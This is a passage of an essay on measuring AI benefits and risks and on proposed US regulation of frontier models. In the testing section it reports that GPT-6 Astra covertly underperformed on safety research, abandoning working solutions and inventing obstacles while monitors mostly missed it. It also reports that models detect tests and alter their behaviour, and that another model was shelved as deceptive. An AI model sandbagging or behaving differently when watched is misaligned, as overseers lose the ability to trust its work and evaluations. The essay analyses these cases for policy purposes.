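METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether skilled users can tell how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), its researchers gave 16 programmers 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether to allow AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

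These programmers had more evidence for judging their tool than a radiologist using CAD has, because they had worked both with and without it within a few months and could see how long a task took. They still got the direction of the effect wrong. But the group was small, and people working on code they already know thoroughly may have less to gain from AI than most.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. According to its follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), programmers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and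 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for that reason, and those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most.

The follow-up supports the view that findings about general-purpose AI go out of date quickly, since the 19% slowdown can no longer be treated as a fact about current tools. Wide use also made a fair comparison harder, as it had with CAD. METR ran into this problem within a year of its first experiment, while with CAD it took about a decade.

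### What tests before release can catch

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Testing therefore kept a flawed product from the public, which is the main purpose of testing before release. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and a company under more commercial pressure might have decided differently.

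The meaning of a pass depends partly on how the developer scores the test. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that some AI model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, the best it can do, and hide its floor, the level it can be relied on to reach.

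A single average score is a poor guide both to what an AI system can do reliably and to what it can do occasionally. People who use AI for everyday work need to know how reliable it is. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, has only about a 67% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. For dangerous abilities, occasional success matters more. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon in only 1% of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting them.

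A test can also fail because the model detects it. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues write in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that more capable models are increasingly able to detect tests and adjust their behaviour, and that METR no longer considers pre-release testing sufficient on its own. Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), and the best model's area under the ROC curve was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Those models are now more than a year old, and current ones may well do better.

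Radiologists read images differently in a laboratory than in the clinic, which could make CAD look better or worse than it is. But if a general-purpose AI model behaves well because it has detected a test, the results will look too good. This effect is probably largest for the models that developers have most reason to worry about.

Watching the model after release doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as capability research.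 OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

Like cancers missed because of CAD, the failure was hard to recognise. A model that gives up on a hard task looks much like one that can't do it, so OpenAI could measure the gap only by comparing the same kind of work under two conditions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap, so a good result for one version would have given false reassurance about the next.

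### Why evidence about catastrophe can't wait

For ordinary benefits, there is a reasonable case for releasing a product first and measuring it afterwards. If an AI tutor teaches nothing, schools lose some money and lesson time, and can stop using it. A tutor's benefit is also much easier to measure than CAD's. A trial that randomly assigned individual students would need about 230 per group to detect a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with about 110,000 women per group to detect a 20% increase in cancers found. Trials that assign whole classes need more students, but a school district could still run one.

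Some possible harms are much worse and may be irreversible. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, or an agent might escape its developer's control and attack computer systems that people depend on. If we waited for outcome data on these harms, we would get it only after a disaster had happened.

A clean record also provides almost no evidence about rare disasters. Suppose AI systems together have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. There is a 97% chance of getting through the first three years without one, so three such years barely help us distinguish this world from one with no risk. By the rule of three, it would take 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is no more than 1%, and the systems would have to stay the same throughout.

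Tests before release are indispensable, even though passing them is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that testing catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 850 models that pass, 40 are dangerous, or nearly 5%, which is too many to call a model safe because it passed. But without the tests, developers would have released 100 dangerous models instead of 40. Failing is also strong evidence of danger, since 40% of the flagged models are dangerous, four times the original share. These numbers are invented, but the same pattern holds for any test that catches many dangerous models and misses some.

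Incident reports were nearly useless for CAD, but they can be valuable for catastrophic risks because near misses are often visible. When a model breaks out of a test environment, for example, investigators can work out what went wrong before a more capable model does the same thing with worse results. The absence of such reports would be much weaker evidence, as GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance suggests.

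The FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for strong monitoring afterwards could work for a tutor or a tool that drafts medical notes, but not where the first problem that monitoring detects might be a disaster.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress have made three proposals to regulate the most advanced models, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

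| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government-set safety standards |
| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

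The MONITOR Act is closest to the FDA's premarket approval. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on audits and reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the July version, which Trahan has since revised. Large developers would have to pass an independent audit every year and report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. The largest would also have to give an independent verifier ongoing access to their records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for a renewable 90 days on a final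 one.

That version also defines acceptable risk, treating a developer's precautions as adequate if the model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". American device law defines safety by a similar balance, which can go wrong. The FDA approved the MammoReader despite suspecting that its benefit was overestimated. If a regulator weighs a catastrophic risk against benefits that the developer only predicts, it could accept a real danger because of an inflated prediction. The duties in the July summary don't require anyone to check later whether the benefits occurred.

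The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them. Testing before internal use matters if a model could do harm inside the company that built it. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow. After release, companies would have to report incidents and would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Liability gives a company a reason to keep looking for problems after it has passed the tests, and CAD's makers mostly lacked that reason.

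Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the biggest problem. The power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. At the current pace, developers would release several generations of models in that time.

### Independent certificates

Other proposals would leave the decision to buyers but give them better information. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare AI to the used-car market in a famous economic model. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for quality, so honest sellers have little reason to provide it. Publishing a model's weaknesses doesn't solve the problem and may hurt a careful company, because competitors and plaintiffs can use the information, while a company that stays silent faces no penalty. They propose a certificate from an independent body. In high-stakes settings, it would require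 evidence of good results for the people affected as well as evidence that the developer had avoided harm.

Such a certificate would have been hard for CAD to earn, but with general-purpose AI it is hard to decide what to certify. The tutor trials suggest that nobody can truthfully certify that a chatbot improves learning, because in Turkey the same model helped or harmed students depending on how the researchers set it up. A certifier could instead assess a particular tutoring product, used in a stated way by students of a stated age. Mukundan and colleagues propose something similar, and add that an institution may have to reconsider past decisions about people if its evidence turns out to be inadequate.

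*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version of an outside assessment. Assessors interview everyone from managers to the people affected by a system, compare its development with a list of good practices, examine its data and test results, and recommend improvements. The team tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about the method. The assessments found problems specific to each system.

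Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown that better development processes cause better outcomes. Showing that would take long studies across many fields. Until someone does them, anyone issuing a certificate based mainly on good process would be assuming a benefit that nobody had measured, as regulators did when they approved CAD.

### Objections to an "FDA for AI"

Support for requiring government approval of AI models has risen and fallen. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says OpenAI once publicly advocated licences for powerful models. The federal government later turned against such regulation for fear of slowing development, and the emerging consensus was that companies should publish their own safety frameworks. By September 2026, a coalition was arguing that voluntary openness was not enough, citing that summer's incidents with AI agents. Its letter to the Senate, which appears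 on the site of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked for mandatory, independent evaluation before deployment.

The most familiar objection to licensing is that it delays products, which is a real drawback when the product is useful, as a good screening tool is. A licence can also protect the companies that already have one, as R2 hoped premarket approval would do for its CAD product. An AI company could have the same motive for supporting strict rules, although companies may also lobby for weak ones. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill circulated by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, could make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

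Critics can also doubt that a regulator would keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed framework, points out that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. Under that framework, the agency is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the institute notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing. The FDA, by comparison, has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices. A regulator could plausibly examine every frontier model closely, though not every product that other companies build on these models.

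The lack of a single intended use is a serious problem for regulators who want to certify benefit, but a smaller one if they want to prevent catastrophe. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lists the dangers it covers, including help with biological or cyber weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, and escape from human control. Testers can check a model for each of these without knowing how customers will use it.

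Another objection to licensing AI, drawn from CAD, is that buyers may take a licence to mean more than it does. A school could read "federally approved" as a sign that a chatbot helps children learn, when the regulator had tested only whether it would help someone build a weapon. Congress could restrict how companies advertise AI licences, as American law already does for 510(k) clearances, and require each licence to list the dangers the tests covered.
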